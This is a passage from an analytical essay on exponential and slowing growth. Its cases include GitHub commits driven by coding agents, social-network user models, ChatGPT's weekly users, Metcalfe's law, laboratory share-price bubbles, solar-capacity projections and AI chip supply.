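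Later figures support this reading. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as in September 2025, which must have had somewhat under 1.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* gives a sixfold rise, which would put September 2025 at 1.2 billion. These monthly counts correspond to 15 to 18 billion commits a year. GitHub was therefore already receiving commits in the autumn of 2025 at least as fast as Daigle reported the following April, so the 14-fold rise is almost certainly an artefact. The same mistake with the newest annual total, 34.3 billion, would produce a 35-fold rise.

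The monthly figures for 2026 are also inconsistent. Brightmoor (2026) cites GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, for a figure of 1.4 billion commits a month in April. In August the company said that the monthly number had since grown to 2.9 billion, according to Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (2026). If September's figure of 7.38 billion were also correct, commits would have grown to two and a half times their previous level in about a month.

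Adding up the months suggests that GitHub changed what it counted. If no month from October 2025 to April 2026 had more than 1.4 billion commits, and no month from May to August had more than 2.9 billion, the year's total including September could be at most 28.8 billion. GitHub's total for those twelve months is 34.3 billion. The earlier monthly figures therefore leave out at least 5.5 billion commits, probably because they used a narrower definition. EconoTimes also reports that GitHub recalculated its 2024 and 2025 figures to make the definitions match.

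| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 986 million | September 2024 to August 2025 | pushes to public projects |
| Close to 5 billion | 2025 | commit pushes sent and received, public projects |
| 275 million a week | early April 2026 | commits, probably public and private |
| 1.4 and 2.9 billion a month | April and August 2026 | commits, probably on a narrower definition than September's |
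| 7.38 billion a month | September 2026 | commits, probably public and private |
| 34.3 billion | October 2025 to September 2026 | commits, public and private |

### Coding agents and a change of regime

Growth on GitHub sped up greatly in 2026, even without the mismatched comparisons. Pushes are the safest evidence because GitHub recalculated the totals for earlier years to match. *Octoverse* (2026) reports 17.9 billion pushes in the year to September 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to EconoTimes. If pushes grew 25% between 2024 and 2025, the latest total is at least 1.8 times the 2025 total. Commits grew five- or sixfold over the last twelve months, doubling about every five months, whereas at 19% a year doubling would take four years.

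Extending the earlier trend by one year from September 2025 would have produced a forecast too low by a factor of more than four. The trend had been steady for six years, through the pandemic and its aftermath, with no sign of the change. GitHub also underestimated the growth. It began to expand its capacity tenfold in October 2025 and had raised the target to thirty times by April, according to Brightmoor.

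This looks like a regime change, a lasting shift in the growth rate that follows a change in what drives the quantity. Until recently the number of commits depended on how many people wrote code and how often each person saved it. AI agents, programs that can carry out a coding task from a written request, add commits without anyone typing the code. Fedorov said the use of agents had accelerated sharply since mid-December 2025. GitHub's yearly report dates a further increase to around June and mentions better models, better tools for agents and more use of cloud computers, but doesn't attribute the increase to any one of them.

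Pull requests give a rough idea of how much of the growth comes from agents. In September, 110 million pull requests began with an agent's first draft, about six times as many as in March, and their share of the total rose from 17% to over 40%. The total therefore rose from about 108 million to at most 275 million, and agents' drafts made up more than half of the increase. Pull requests without an agent's first draft rose too, from about 90 million to perhaps 165 million. Some of that rise may also be due to AI, since people use it for code they submit themselves.

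The figures fit two different accounts, so they do not show that the new growth is exponential. Agents may have permanently raised the growth rate, for example because each improvement in them leads people to hand over more work. Or they may be causing a large one-time increase as programmers switch to them, in which case growth would slow again once most had switched. The share of pull requests that start with an agent's draft can only rise from 40% to 100%, which limits this source of growth, though the number of pull requests per person has no obvious limit. On a logarithmic axis, a one-time increase looks like an S-curve on top of the old trend, and its first half is hard to tell from a lasting acceleration. Twelve months of data, with definitions that changed during that time, are not enough to tell which account is right.

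The number of commits is also a less reliable measure of the amount of software than it used to be. The average commit size hardly changed between 1995 and 2006, so Deshpande and Riehle could treat growth in commits as growth in code. This may not hold for agents, which may commit after every small step. Tom's Hardware reports that commits grew sixfold in a year, while merged pull requests, the changes that projects accepted, grew only fourfold. Part of the increase in commits therefore comes from agents and programmers dividing their work into smaller commits. Even merged pull requests measure activity rather than the amount of software, and some of them replace or delete code.

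GitHub's comparison of projects with and without a configuration file for agents has a similar weakness. Among projects created during the year, those with such a file had eight times as many commits on average. But people probably set up agents most often on projects where they plan to do the most work, so the file may account for only part of the difference.

Physical limits are already causing occasional slowdowns. In August a component in one of GitHub's data centres could not keep up with a new peak in traffic, and several services went down for more than seven hours. During 2026 the company added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage. If its computing load rises in proportion to commits, and commits keep growing fivefold each year, thirty times the capacity of April 2026 would be enough for about two years.

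## Growth in the number of users

A person counts as one user however active they are, so the number of users grows only when new people join or lapsed ones return. On many platforms, existing users cause much of this growth because they invite people they know and make the service more useful to others.

### How users recruit users

Suppose each new user sends i invitations, and a fraction a of the people who receive them join. Each user then brings in

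k = i·a

others. Marketers call k the viral coefficient, and it works like R0 in an epidemic. If 1,000 people join at the start, they recruit 1,000·k others, who recruit 1,000·k² in turn. With five invitations each and 12% acceptance, k is 0.6. The rounds bring in 600, 360 and 216 people, and the total never passes 1,000/(1 − 0.6), or 2,500. With 25% acceptance k is 1.25, so each round is a quarter larger than the one before and the number of users doubles about every three rounds. Growth of this kind continues only while each group of users recruits more than its own number.

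The length of a round matters as much as k. If τ is the time between when a person joins and when their friends join, the continuous growth rate is ln k / τ. A service with a k of 1.25 and weekly rounds doubles in 22 days, faster than one with a k of 2 and monthly rounds.

Network effects can raise k at first, because more people accept invitations, and fewer leave, once their friends have joined. But every new user leaves one fewer person to recruit. If invitations go out at random and a share s of the possible users has joined, k falls to its starting value times 1 − s. If k starts at 1.25, it reaches 1 when 20% have joined, and each round after that is smaller than the last. If people send invitations only when they join, recruitment stops with about 37% of the possible users signed up. In the logistic model, members keep inviting people indefinitely, so recruitment does not stop early.

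The remaining non-users are also harder to persuade, since many of them have already declined an invitation. *Modeling and Predicting the Growth and Death of Membership-based Websites* (Ribeiro, 2013) cites several studies of this effect. The first few invitations raise a person's chance of joining in proportion to their number, but each later one adds less.

### Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia publishes a record of every edit, so researchers can count its contributors directly. Voß (2005), in *Measuring Wikipedia*, did this for the German edition. From April 2002 to February 2005, the number of active contributors (those with at least five edits in a month) grew about 18% a month, doubling every 4.2 months. The numbers of words and links grew equally fast, while the number of articles grew 13.8% a month.

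Around March 2005 the German edition's growth abruptly became linear. Voß suspected that the servers could not keep up and thought the change might be temporary. He saw no evidence that exponential growth would end, though he noted that it could not last forever. A year later Quiggin (2006), in *wikipedia doubling time*, calculated that the trend would produce a billion articles in 2016. He did not believe this and thought 10 million was a safer estimate. The English edition, the largest, had about 5 million at the start of 2016.

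Suh, Convertino and colleagues examined 224 million edits to English Wikipedia in *The Singularity is Not Near* (2009). The number of people who made at least one edit in a month peaked at 820,532 in March 2007, then fluctuated between 650,000 and 810,000. Monthly edits stopped growing at about the same time.

Suh and colleagues offered four explanations:

- Established editors had become more resistant to new material. Excluding vandalism, the share of edits that other editors undid rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 5.8% in 2008, and occasional editors fared worst. The share of new pages that survived fell from 78% in 2005 to 72% in 2007.
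- Rules and coordination took up more of the volunteers' time.
- Editors had already covered the easy topics.
- The editing tools had not kept up with the size of the project.

They had direct measurements for the first explanation and earlier studies for the second, but described the other two as speculation. Resistance alone does not explain the timing well. It had been rising steadily since 2005, but the number of editors kept growing until March 2007, when growth stopped in all activity groups at once. A shortage of easy topics could also have caused both the slowdown and the extra conflict.

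*A Two-Phase Model for Wikipedia Growth* (Stolfi, 2009) fits the article count with two exponential phases and a fairly sharp change between them, centred on January 2006. Wikipedia had barred unregistered visitors from creating English articles a month earlier. Because the change took about a year, the timing is weak evidence that the new rule caused it.

Wikipedia's volunteers replaced their own exponential model with logistic curves that levelled off at 3, 3.5 or 4 million articles. These ceilings were too low, as early estimates of a ceiling often are. The English edition passed 4 million articles in 2012 and 7 million in 2025, and Wikipedia's page on its own size describes nearly linear growth from 2018 to 2019. The number of editors fell, however. Tom Simonite reported in MIT Technology Review in 2013 that the English edition had 31,000 active editors that summer, down from more than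 51,000 in 2007. Because articles accumulate, the total can keep growing even as the number of editors shrinks.

### A forecast that Facebook would collapse

MySpace, a social network founded in 2003, peaked in 2008 and had sunk into obscurity by 2011. Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, built a model of its rise and fall and applied it to Facebook. Let S be the people who might join, I the users, R the people who have left or refuse to join, and N the total. Then

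dS/dt = −β·I·S/N

dI/dt = β·I·S/N − ν·I·R/N

dR/dt = ν·I·R/N.

People join through contact with users, much as they catch an infection. They also leave through contact, because they lose interest when their friends do. At the start, nearly everyone has yet to join (S) and almost nobody has left (R), so the number of users grows exponentially at rate β.

Cannarella and Spechler had no user counts, so they used the weekly number of Google searches for each network's name. For MySpace, their model had a squared error 75% lower than a standard epidemic model in which users leave at a constant rate. This is modest support for their model, since it has an extra parameter and they fitted it to the whole rise and fall instead of forecasting any part of it.

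Searches for Facebook began to decline after 2012. The fitted curve predicted that Facebook would fall to 20% of its peak by about the end of 2014, with a range from July 2014 to February 2016. The paper's conclusion gave a later date, predicting that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017.

Cannarella and Spechler's model assumes that the network will collapse, so fitting it to data only estimates when. They acknowledge that everyone eventually leaves if even one person opposes the network at the start, because R, the number of opponents, can never shrink. *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks* (Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam, 2016) extends the model to allow any proportion of members to stay for good. Both versions start with the same exponential growth, so early growth cannot show whether a network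 will die.

The date was also poorly determined. In the best fit, about two people in a million opposed Facebook at the start. That share was one in a billion for the earliest forecast in the range and four in ten thousand for the latest, but the squared errors of all three fits were within 15% of one another. The data therefore left the starting share, which triggers the collapse, uncertain by a factor of about 400,000.

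Within days, Facebook data scientists Mike Develin, Lada Adamic and Sean Taylor replied by applying the method to searches for "Princeton", the university where Cannarella and Spechler worked. Planet Princeton's *Facebook Pokes Fun at Princeton, Debunks Study* (2014) reports their forecasts that Princeton would have half its students by 2018 and none by 2021, and that the world would run out of air by 2060. The Register's *Facebook debunks Princeton's STUDY OF DOOM in epic comeback* (2014) quotes their serious point, that "some methods of analysis lead to pretty crazy conclusions". They were right to criticize the search data, though they did not address the equations. People had once reached Facebook by typing its name into Google, but by 2014 more than half of its users opened it on mobile devices.

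Facebook's annual reports show what happened to the number of people who used it each month.

| December | Monthly users, millions | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 360 | |
| 2010 | 608 | 69% |
| 2011 | 845 | 39% |
| 2012 | 1,056 | 25% |
| 2013 | 1,228 | 16% |
| 2014 | 1,393 | 13% |
| 2015 | 1,591 | 14% |
| 2016 | 1,860 | 17% |
| 2017 | 2,129 | 14% |

Facebook's monthly users had grown by 73% by the end of the period in which it was predicted to lose 80% of its users. Daily users also rose, from 757 million to 1.4 billion, so the monthly growth did not coincide with a drop in activity.

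A logistic forecast would also have failed, though less badly. A straight line through the growth rates for 2011 to 2013, plotted against the number of users, reaches zero growth at about 1.5 billion users. Facebook passed that number in 2015 and had over 3 billion users by 2023. Growth had instead stayed between 13% and 17% for five years, probably because cheap smartphones kept bringing new people online. This slower growth was closer to a true exponential than the early growth that people often call exponential, whose rate fell rapidly.

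### Models tested on later data

Ribeiro's model lets people come back. It divides a site's possible audience C into active members A, inactive members I and non-members U, with

dA/dt = λ·U + γ·A·U/C + α·A·I/C − β·A.

Advertising recruits non-members at rate λ, and active members recruit them at rate γ. Active members lapse at rate β and draw inactive members back at rate α. While almost everyone is a non-member, recruitment by members produces exponential growth, whereas advertising produces a curve that is steepest at launch.

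Once nearly everyone in the audience has joined, U is close to zero, and the number of active members depends only on α and β. It settles at C·(1 − β/α) if α is larger than β, and otherwise falls to zero. When most members are inactive, α/β is the number of lapsed members that one active member brings back before lapsing. This ratio must exceed 1 for the site to keep active members, just as k must exceed 1 for invitations to sustain growth. A site can therefore recruit new members quickly and still eventually lose all its active members.

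Ribeiro tested the model on 22 sites, using daily visitor figures for 2007 to 2013 from Alexa, a web analytics company. He fitted it to the first 25% to 60% of each record and forecast the rest, although he used a few months of the later data to choose between fits. The model classified ten sites as doomed, including those of the Occupy Wall Street and Tea Party movements, and twelve as lasting, including Facebook, LinkedIn and Netflix. The Facebook data he fitted reached 37% of internet users. Three of the four versions of the fit predicted a plateau near 45%, which matched the next three years of data.

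Other forecasts were wrong. LinkedIn, the Huffington Post and a parenting forum all grew larger than predicted, and two of the doomed sites lost users faster than predicted. Ribeiro also made the test easier by picking well-known successes and taking failures from a list of dead startups. He points out that the method can identify a doomed site only after its traffic has started to fall. Investors would most like to know earlier, while the site is still growing.

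Zang, Cui and Faloutsos (2016) questioned whether early growth is exponential at all. For *Beyond Sigmoids* they studied several networks, including WeChat, a Chinese messaging service with 300 million users by 2013, and found that the number of users grew as a power of time. Their NetTide model is

dn/dt = (β/t^θ)·n·(N − n),

where n is the number of users, N is the ceiling and t is the age of the network. With θ = 0 this is the logistic curve. With θ above zero, the chance of recruiting someone decays as the network ages, even if plenty of non-users remain. If θ is 1, then n grows like t^(βN) while it is far below the ceiling. With βN equal to 3, for example, growth is about 30% a month at ten months and 6% a month at fifty months.

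NetTide forecast WeChat's growth for more than 730 days with an error of 3%. This is strong evidence from a single network, but it doesn't show that age causes the slowdown. The sub-exponential power equation, in which growth slows with size, also gives growth that follows a power of time.

### Metcalfe's law

In the 1980s Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking technology, proposed that a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users. The usual argument is that n users can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the possible connections.

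In 2006 Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly objected to Metcalfe's law, under which a network of n users is worth about n², because most pairs of users never communicate. If a person's tenth most valuable contact is worth a tenth as much as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as much, and so on, that person's contacts are together worth about ln n, and the whole network about n·ln n. When a network grows from a million users to a billion, value per user rises a thousandfold under Metcalfe's law but only by half under n·ln n.

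Metcalfe was the first to test the law on real data, fitting it to Facebook's revenue in 2013. Zhang, Liu and Xu (2015), in *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law*, then used about ten years of data from Facebook and Tencent, which owns WeChat, and found that the square law had a much smaller error than three rival formulas. But Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent data fit a cube law better than Metcalfe's law*, found with newer data that value had grown as the cube of the number of users.

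The exponent relating Facebook's revenue to its number of users, calculated from its annual reports, rose over time. Between 2009 and 2013 revenue grew 10.1-fold, from $777 million to $7.9 billion, while users grew 3.4-fold, which gives an exponent of ln 10.1 / ln 3.4, or 1.9. Between 2013 and 2019 revenue grew ninefold while users only doubled, which gives 3.1. An exponent that changes this much is not a law of network size. Over those years Facebook also learned to sell advertising on phones, bought Instagram and charged more per advertisement. Fitting revenue to user numbers alone treats the effects of these changes as effects of user growth.

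The economist Leo Van Hove made a similar criticism in two 2016 papers. In *Metcalfe's Law and Network Quality*, he argues that value may depend on a network's quality as well as its size. In *Testing Metcalfe's law*, he adds that a proper test must identify the kind of network effect and the market in which it occurs. The type of service matters too. *Networks, Revenues and Enterprise Value* found that the square law fitted Facebook best, while value at Netflix, whose customers mostly do not communicate with one another, was proportional to the number of users.

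The data so far can neither confirm the square law nor rule out its rival, the n·ln n formula. Facebook's revenue per user tripled between 2009 and 2013, whereas that formula allows a rise of only 6%, but it could still be right if other changes raised revenue. Gwern's commentary *Metcalfe's Law* therefore goes too far in concluding that the data contradict the critics.

Even if a network's value did grow with the square of its number of users, as Metcalfe's law states, the number of users would not necessarily grow faster than exponentially. That would happen only if the extra value per user raised the number of new users per existing user, and Facebook's annual user growth rate fell from 69% to 16% while its revenue per user tripled. Metcalfe himself modelled Facebook's user numbers with an S-shaped curve he called the netoid, and Zhang and colleagues found that it also matched Tencent's.

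### ChatGPT from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and has since occasionally announced its number of weekly users, in round numbers. The Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) lists most of the earlier figures. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* covers August and September 2026, and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* has the latest figure, from 3 December. The table adds OpenAI's announcement of 400 million in February 2025.

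| Interval | Weekly users, millions | Growth per month | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 | 7% | 10 months |
| August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 to 400 | 13% | 6 months |
| February to October 2025 | 400 to 800 | 10% | 7.5 months |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 to 900 | 2.5% | 28 months |
| February to mid-August 2026 | 900 to 1,000 | 1.9% | 36 months |
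| Mid-August to late September 2026 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 13% | 6 months |
| Late September to early December 2026 | 1,200 to "over 1,200" | unknown | unknown |

The growth rate stayed between 7% and 13% a month while the number of users doubled three times, so an exponential with a doubling time of about eight months fits the first two years of weekly figures fairly well. The growth rate then fell by three quarters within a few months.

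OpenAI appears to have expected the earlier trend to continue. At 10% a month, ChatGPT would have grown from 800 million weekly users in early October 2025 to a billion in late December, and *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company aimed to reach a billion by the end of 2025. ChatGPT reached a billion about eight months late. If the trend had continued until late September 2026, it would have had 2.4 billion users, twice the number OpenAI reported.

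The growth rate for the rebound in August and September is the least reliable in the table. It covers only six weeks, so rounding in the user counts affects it greatly. If the true figures were 1.05 and 1.15 billion, growth was 6% a month instead of 13%. Students returning to school may also have added users, and OpenAI described the September figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include people who use its other products. The average from February to December 2026, about 3% a month, is more reliable.

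News reports attribute the slowdown to competition. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) cites US media for this, and 문 names Google and Anthropic. It is less likely that ChatGPT was running out of new people to reach. About 6 billion people use the internet, and ChatGPT had reached only 13% of them when its growth dropped. On a logistic curve with that ceiling, growth would have been about 13% below its initial rate. A logistic curve drawn through the growth rates before and after October 2025 has a ceiling of roughly 940 million, which ChatGPT had passed by August.

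Rival services did grow quickly. The mobile app for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, went from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb reported in The News in Data. That is an average of about 27% a month, from a small base. But many people use more than one assistant, so these figures do not show how many of Claude's users would otherwise have joined ChatGPT.

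In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, and in December it reported more than 100 million paying users. If both counts use the same definition, paying users grew nearly 6% a month, about twice as fast as weekly users.

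## Growth in prices, sales and investment

A share price can double in a month even if the company gains no customers and sells nothing extra, because buyers pay for the profits they expect in later years. Companies also decide how many factories and data centres to build based on the growth they expect.

### Seventy-five years of share prices

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, closed 1949 at 16.76 and 2024 at 5,881.63. That is a 351-fold rise, or 8.1% a year before adding dividends or subtracting inflation. The index looks nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. Some growth of this kind is expected because companies reinvest part of their profits and inflation raises their sales in dollars.

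The chart's scale also makes the fit look better than it is. The index lost 38% of its value in 2008, but that fall takes up only 8% of the height of a logarithmic chart tall enough to show the whole 351-fold rise. The standard deviation of the yearly change in the index's logarithm was about 16%. Because of these swings, the index compounded at only 8.1% a year, although its average yearly change was 9.5%.

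The measured growth rate depends heavily on the years chosen.

| From the end of | To the end of | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 1953 | 0.1% |
| 1949 | 1999 | 9.4% |
| 1964 | 1981 | 2.2% |
| 1981 | 1999 | 14.8% |
| 1999 | 2012 | −0.2% |
| 2009 | 2024 | 11.7% |

US consumer prices tripled between 1964 and 1981, so the index lost about half its purchasing power even though the table shows it growing over that period.

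Prices can take years to return to the straight line on the chart, which makes the line hard to use for forecasting. An investor who extended the 1949 to 1994 line to the end of 1996 would have got 532, while the index stood at 741, 39% higher. Over the next three years the index doubled to 1,469, and it did not end a year below the line until 2008. By then the line had risen to 1,286, and the index, at 903, was still higher than it had been at the end of 1996, when it already looked too expensive.

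The trend line is also uncertain because it depends on the end year used to measure growth. Extending the 1949–1994 growth rate to 2024 gives 4,174, and the actual index was 41% higher. Extending the 1949–1999 rate gives 13,757, and the actual index was 57% lower.

If share prices follow a random walk with drift, the index has no fixed trend line to return to. Under that model's error formula, with 75 yearly changes, a forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.7 ten years ahead and 2.3 twenty years ahead. Prices may not be a pure random walk, because the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller found that when US shares were expensive relative to past profits, returns over the following decade tended to be poor. Their finding concerns the ratio of price to profit, so it doesn't support fitting a trend line to prices alone, and it is little help in forecasting the next year or two.

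### Prices that rise because people expect a rise

Suppose a share pays a dividend of 3 every period and buyers want a return of 5%. They will pay

price now = (expected price next period + 3) / 1.05.

If everyone expects the price to stay at 60, this gives 63/1.05 = 60. Economists call 60 the fundamental price because the dividend alone justifies it.

The equation has other solutions. If the price is 70, it exceeds the fundamental price by 10, and buyers break even as long as they expect the excess to be 10.5 next period, then 11.03, and so on. Economists call this a rational bubble because each buyer acts sensibly given what the others will pay. The excess grows exponentially, at exactly 5% a period.

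People who see a price rise may expect it to rise faster still. These expectations push up the price, and the higher price raises expectations again, so the growth rate itself can increase. This loop is hard to observe in real markets because news about profits and interest rates also moves prices. Cars Hommes and colleagues removed the news by setting up a market in a laboratory. *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes, 2012) analyses the prices from that market.

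Six groups of six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. A computer averaged each group's forecasts and put the average into the equation above. Participants knew the dividend and the interest rate, so they could have worked out the fundamental price of 60. But they earned money for predicting the actual price, which depended on what the others predicted. If all six expected 100, the price became 103/1.05, or 98.1, so nearly any forecast the group shared turned out to be nearly correct.

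Five of the six groups produced bubbles. Hüsler and colleagues studied groups 2, 3 and 4, because the bubbles in two of the others were too short for their method. They fitted the equation

ln(x(t)/x(t−1)) = a + b·x(t−1),

where x is the excess over 60. If b is zero the excess grows exponentially, and if b is positive its growth rate rises with its size. They estimated a and b for many combinations of starting and ending periods. In windows early in a bubble, b was indistinguishable from zero. In later windows it was usually positive at the 95% level, so the bubbles began exponentially and then accelerated. The change came around period 14 in group 2 and period 20 in group 3.

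In the paper's example of how small b can be, both columns start with an excess of 60 and grow about 10% in the first period. In the second column, b is 0.0001.

| Period | Excess at a constant 10% | Excess with feedback | Growth with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97 | 96 | 10% |
| 10 | 156 | 156 | 11% |
| 15 | 251 | 265 | 12% |
| 20 | 404 | 483 | 14% |
| 23 | 537 | 739 | 16% |

For ten periods the two are nearly identical. In continuous time the feedback equation is dx/dt = ax + bx². The first term dominates while x is small, which gives exponential growth, and the second dominates later, which gives hyperbolic growth. With these numbers, x reaches infinity after about 32 periods.

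Hüsler and colleagues also tried an equation in which growth depends on the previous period's growth instead of on the price. It fitted worse, and they conclude that traders base their expectations on how high the price has gone. The result is convincing for these three groups, but the evidence is weaker than the number of windows makes it look, because overlapping windows reuse the same 15 to 25 prices.

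How far it applies to real markets is less clear. Nobody in the experiment bought anything or risked savings, and the rules gave no weight to anyone who knew the fundamental price. In one group, a single participant apparently misplaced a decimal point and interrupted the bubble for several periods. Hüsler and colleagues mention a similar experiment with a robot trader that always pushed the price towards its fundamental value. Prices swung around that value, and long bubbles did not form. Real markets have many more traders, and some of them bet against a price they consider too high.

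### A test for explosive growth

A bubble of this kind grows at least as fast as the interest rate, while dividends usually grow more slowly, so the ratio of price to dividend should explode. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*, by Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu (2015), developed a test based on this idea and applied it to the monthly price–dividend ratio of the S&P 500 and its predecessors from January 1871 to December 2010.

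The test works as follows:

1. Take a window of consecutive months and fit the equation Δy(t) = α + β·y(t−1) + error, where y is the ratio and Δy its change since the previous month. The full version adds a few earlier changes to deal with persistence.
2. Look at β. If it is zero, the ratio is a random walk. If it is negative, the ratio tends to return to an average. If it is positive, a high ratio leads to a further rise, and the series is explosive. Divide the estimate of β by its standard error to measure how strong the evidence is.
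3. Repeat this for every window longer than a set minimum, with every possible starting and ending month, and keep the largest result.
4. Run the same search on thousands of simulated random walks. The largest of many results will be high by chance, so the real one counts only if it exceeds what 95% of the random walks produce.
5. To date the episodes, take each month in turn and find the largest result among the windows that end in that month. An episode starts when this exceeds its own simulated threshold and ends when it falls back below.

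The changing start date is the main improvement on an earlier version, which began every window at the first observation. A long window can contain a boom, a crash and another boom, which together look like a series that keeps returning to its average. The earlier version could therefore miss the second boom.

The test flags the run-up to the crash of 1929, the mid-1950s, the period before the crash of October 1987, and the late 1990s, along with several shorter episodes. These are mostly the booms that a financial historian would name, which is encouraging. But the researchers knew the history, as does everyone who judges the result, so hindsight may have influenced both the test and the judgment of its success.

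A positive β also does not show that investors overpaid. The ratio would rise in the same way if they had good reason to expect faster dividend growth, or if they accepted a lower return. The 1950s look like such a case. The S&P 500 rose from 36 at the end of 1954 to 47 at the end of 1956 and fell only to 40 a year later, so most people who bought at the start of the episode never faced a large loss.

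Early 2009 is also flagged as a bubble, even though prices were collapsing at the time. β measures whether departures from the average get larger in either direction, so a crash can be mistaken for a bubble.

David Harvey and colleagues (2016) showed that tests of this kind also find explosive episodes too often when volatility, the size of random shocks, varies over time, as it does in share prices. They proposed setting the thresholds using the data's own pattern of volatility, and later versions of the method do this.

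In a 2008 survey cited by Hüsler and colleagues, Refet Gürkaynak found that for every paper reporting a bubble, another fitted the same data equally well without one. The survey predates this test, but the problem remains because no test of prices can show what investors ought to have expected.

A flag also doesn't show an investor when to sell. The test dates the start of the internet boom to late 1995, when the S&P 500 was at about 600. Even at its lowest close in the crash that followed, in October 2002, the index was higher, at 777. *Bubbles for Fama*, by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You (2019), examined 40 cases since the 1920s in which the shares of a US industry had at least doubled in two years. In 21 of them, the shares then fell 40% or more within the next two years. Rapid growth makes a crash much more likely than usual, but one followed in only about half of these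 cases.

### Solar power and the slowdown that kept not arriving

Sales forecasters have to decide when growth will slow, and the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, repeatedly predicted a slowdown in solar power too early. In 2009 it projected that capacity would rise from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030, according to *The exponential growth of solar power will change the world* (The Economist, 2024). The world passed 244 gigawatts in 2016. The agency's projection implied growth of 12% a year, but capacity grew about 44% a year over those seven years.

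Later projections were wrong in the same way, from a higher starting point. Auke Hoekstra, an energy researcher at Eindhoven, plotted each year's projection against actual installations. Most projections show yearly installations staying close to the latest figure or declining, while actual installations kept rising.

Holding annual solar installations constant in a forecast implies that the growth rate of capacity will fall sharply. At the end of 2016 the world had about 300 gigawatts of solar capacity and had added 75 during the year. If it had kept adding 75 a year, capacity would have grown 25% in 2017 but only 12.5% in 2021, after reaching 600 gigawatts. Actual installations passed 200 gigawatts a year in 2022.

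The agency's main scenarios describe the effects of policies that governments have already adopted or announced, and it has always said that they are not forecasts. This is a fair defence of any single projection but a weaker one of a series, because governments kept adding policies and panels kept getting cheaper as production grew, in line with Wright's law. Lower prices brought in more buyers, which increased production further. A model that omits this feedback will project flat sales year after year.

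Forecasts that extended the growth rate would also have been badly wrong, at least at first. The table uses rounded totals from REN21, a renewable-energy network, and the IEA's photovoltaic programme.

| End of year | Solar capacity, gigawatts | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 23 | |
| 2011 | 70 | 74% |
| 2016 | 303 | 34% |
| 2022 | 1,185 | 26% |
| 2024 | about 2,200 | about 36% |

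An exponential curve through installed capacity in 2009 and 2011 predicts 1,130 gigawatts for 2016, nearly four times the actual total. A curve through 2011 and 2016 predicts about 1,750 gigawatts for 2022, about 50% above the actual total. If annual installations had stayed at their 2016 level, the 2022 total would have been about 750 gigawatts, more than a third too low. The annual growth rate fell by more than half between 2011 and 2016, but then stayed near 30% through almost three further doublings of capacity.

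### The supply of AI chips

AI chip sales are a more recent case of a growth rate that fell and then held. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter. This total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the 2023 rate, it would double every 4.6 months.

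Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales show the slowdown. They convert every chip into the number of H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023) with the same computing power. In the last quarter of 2022 Nvidia sold the equivalent of about 77,000 H100s, and a year later it sold 450,000, a 5.8-fold rise. From the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, sales rose 2.4-fold, from 343,000 to 832,000. The surge of 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and coincided with the arrival of the H100 itself, so it looks like a one-time jump to a new level of demand. An exponential fitted to that year alone would have predicted far too many sales by 2025.

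Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI adds that Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. Two and a half years at this pace contain just over three doublings, too few to rule out a gradual slowdown.

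Total capacity builds up from sales, so, as expected, its growth has slowed with a delay after sales growth fell to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total was growing 3.3-fold a year from 2022. It tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that it grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year. These figures use somewhat different measures of computing power, so the match is only rough.

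Li's title shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Inference means running finished models rather than training them, and the 4.6-fold rise is in the capacity to run AI agents. Newer chips' performance at this work has grown much faster than their raw arithmetic speed. The larger figure is the right one for estimating how many agents the world can run, and the smaller one for estimating the number of calculations.

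Growth in computing power also combines growth in the number of chips with improvement in each chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) separated the two for the largest machines, whose performance also doubled every nine months. The number of chips in a leading machine and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year, which together increased the machine's performance about 2.5-fold a year. If the number of chips stopped growing but each chip kept improving at the same rate, performance would still double about every 18 months.

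Spending grows more slowly than computing power for the same reason. *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (Downing, 2026) reports a 73% rise in a year, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months. The US Census figure it uses excludes servers and racks, which cost far more than the buildings.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

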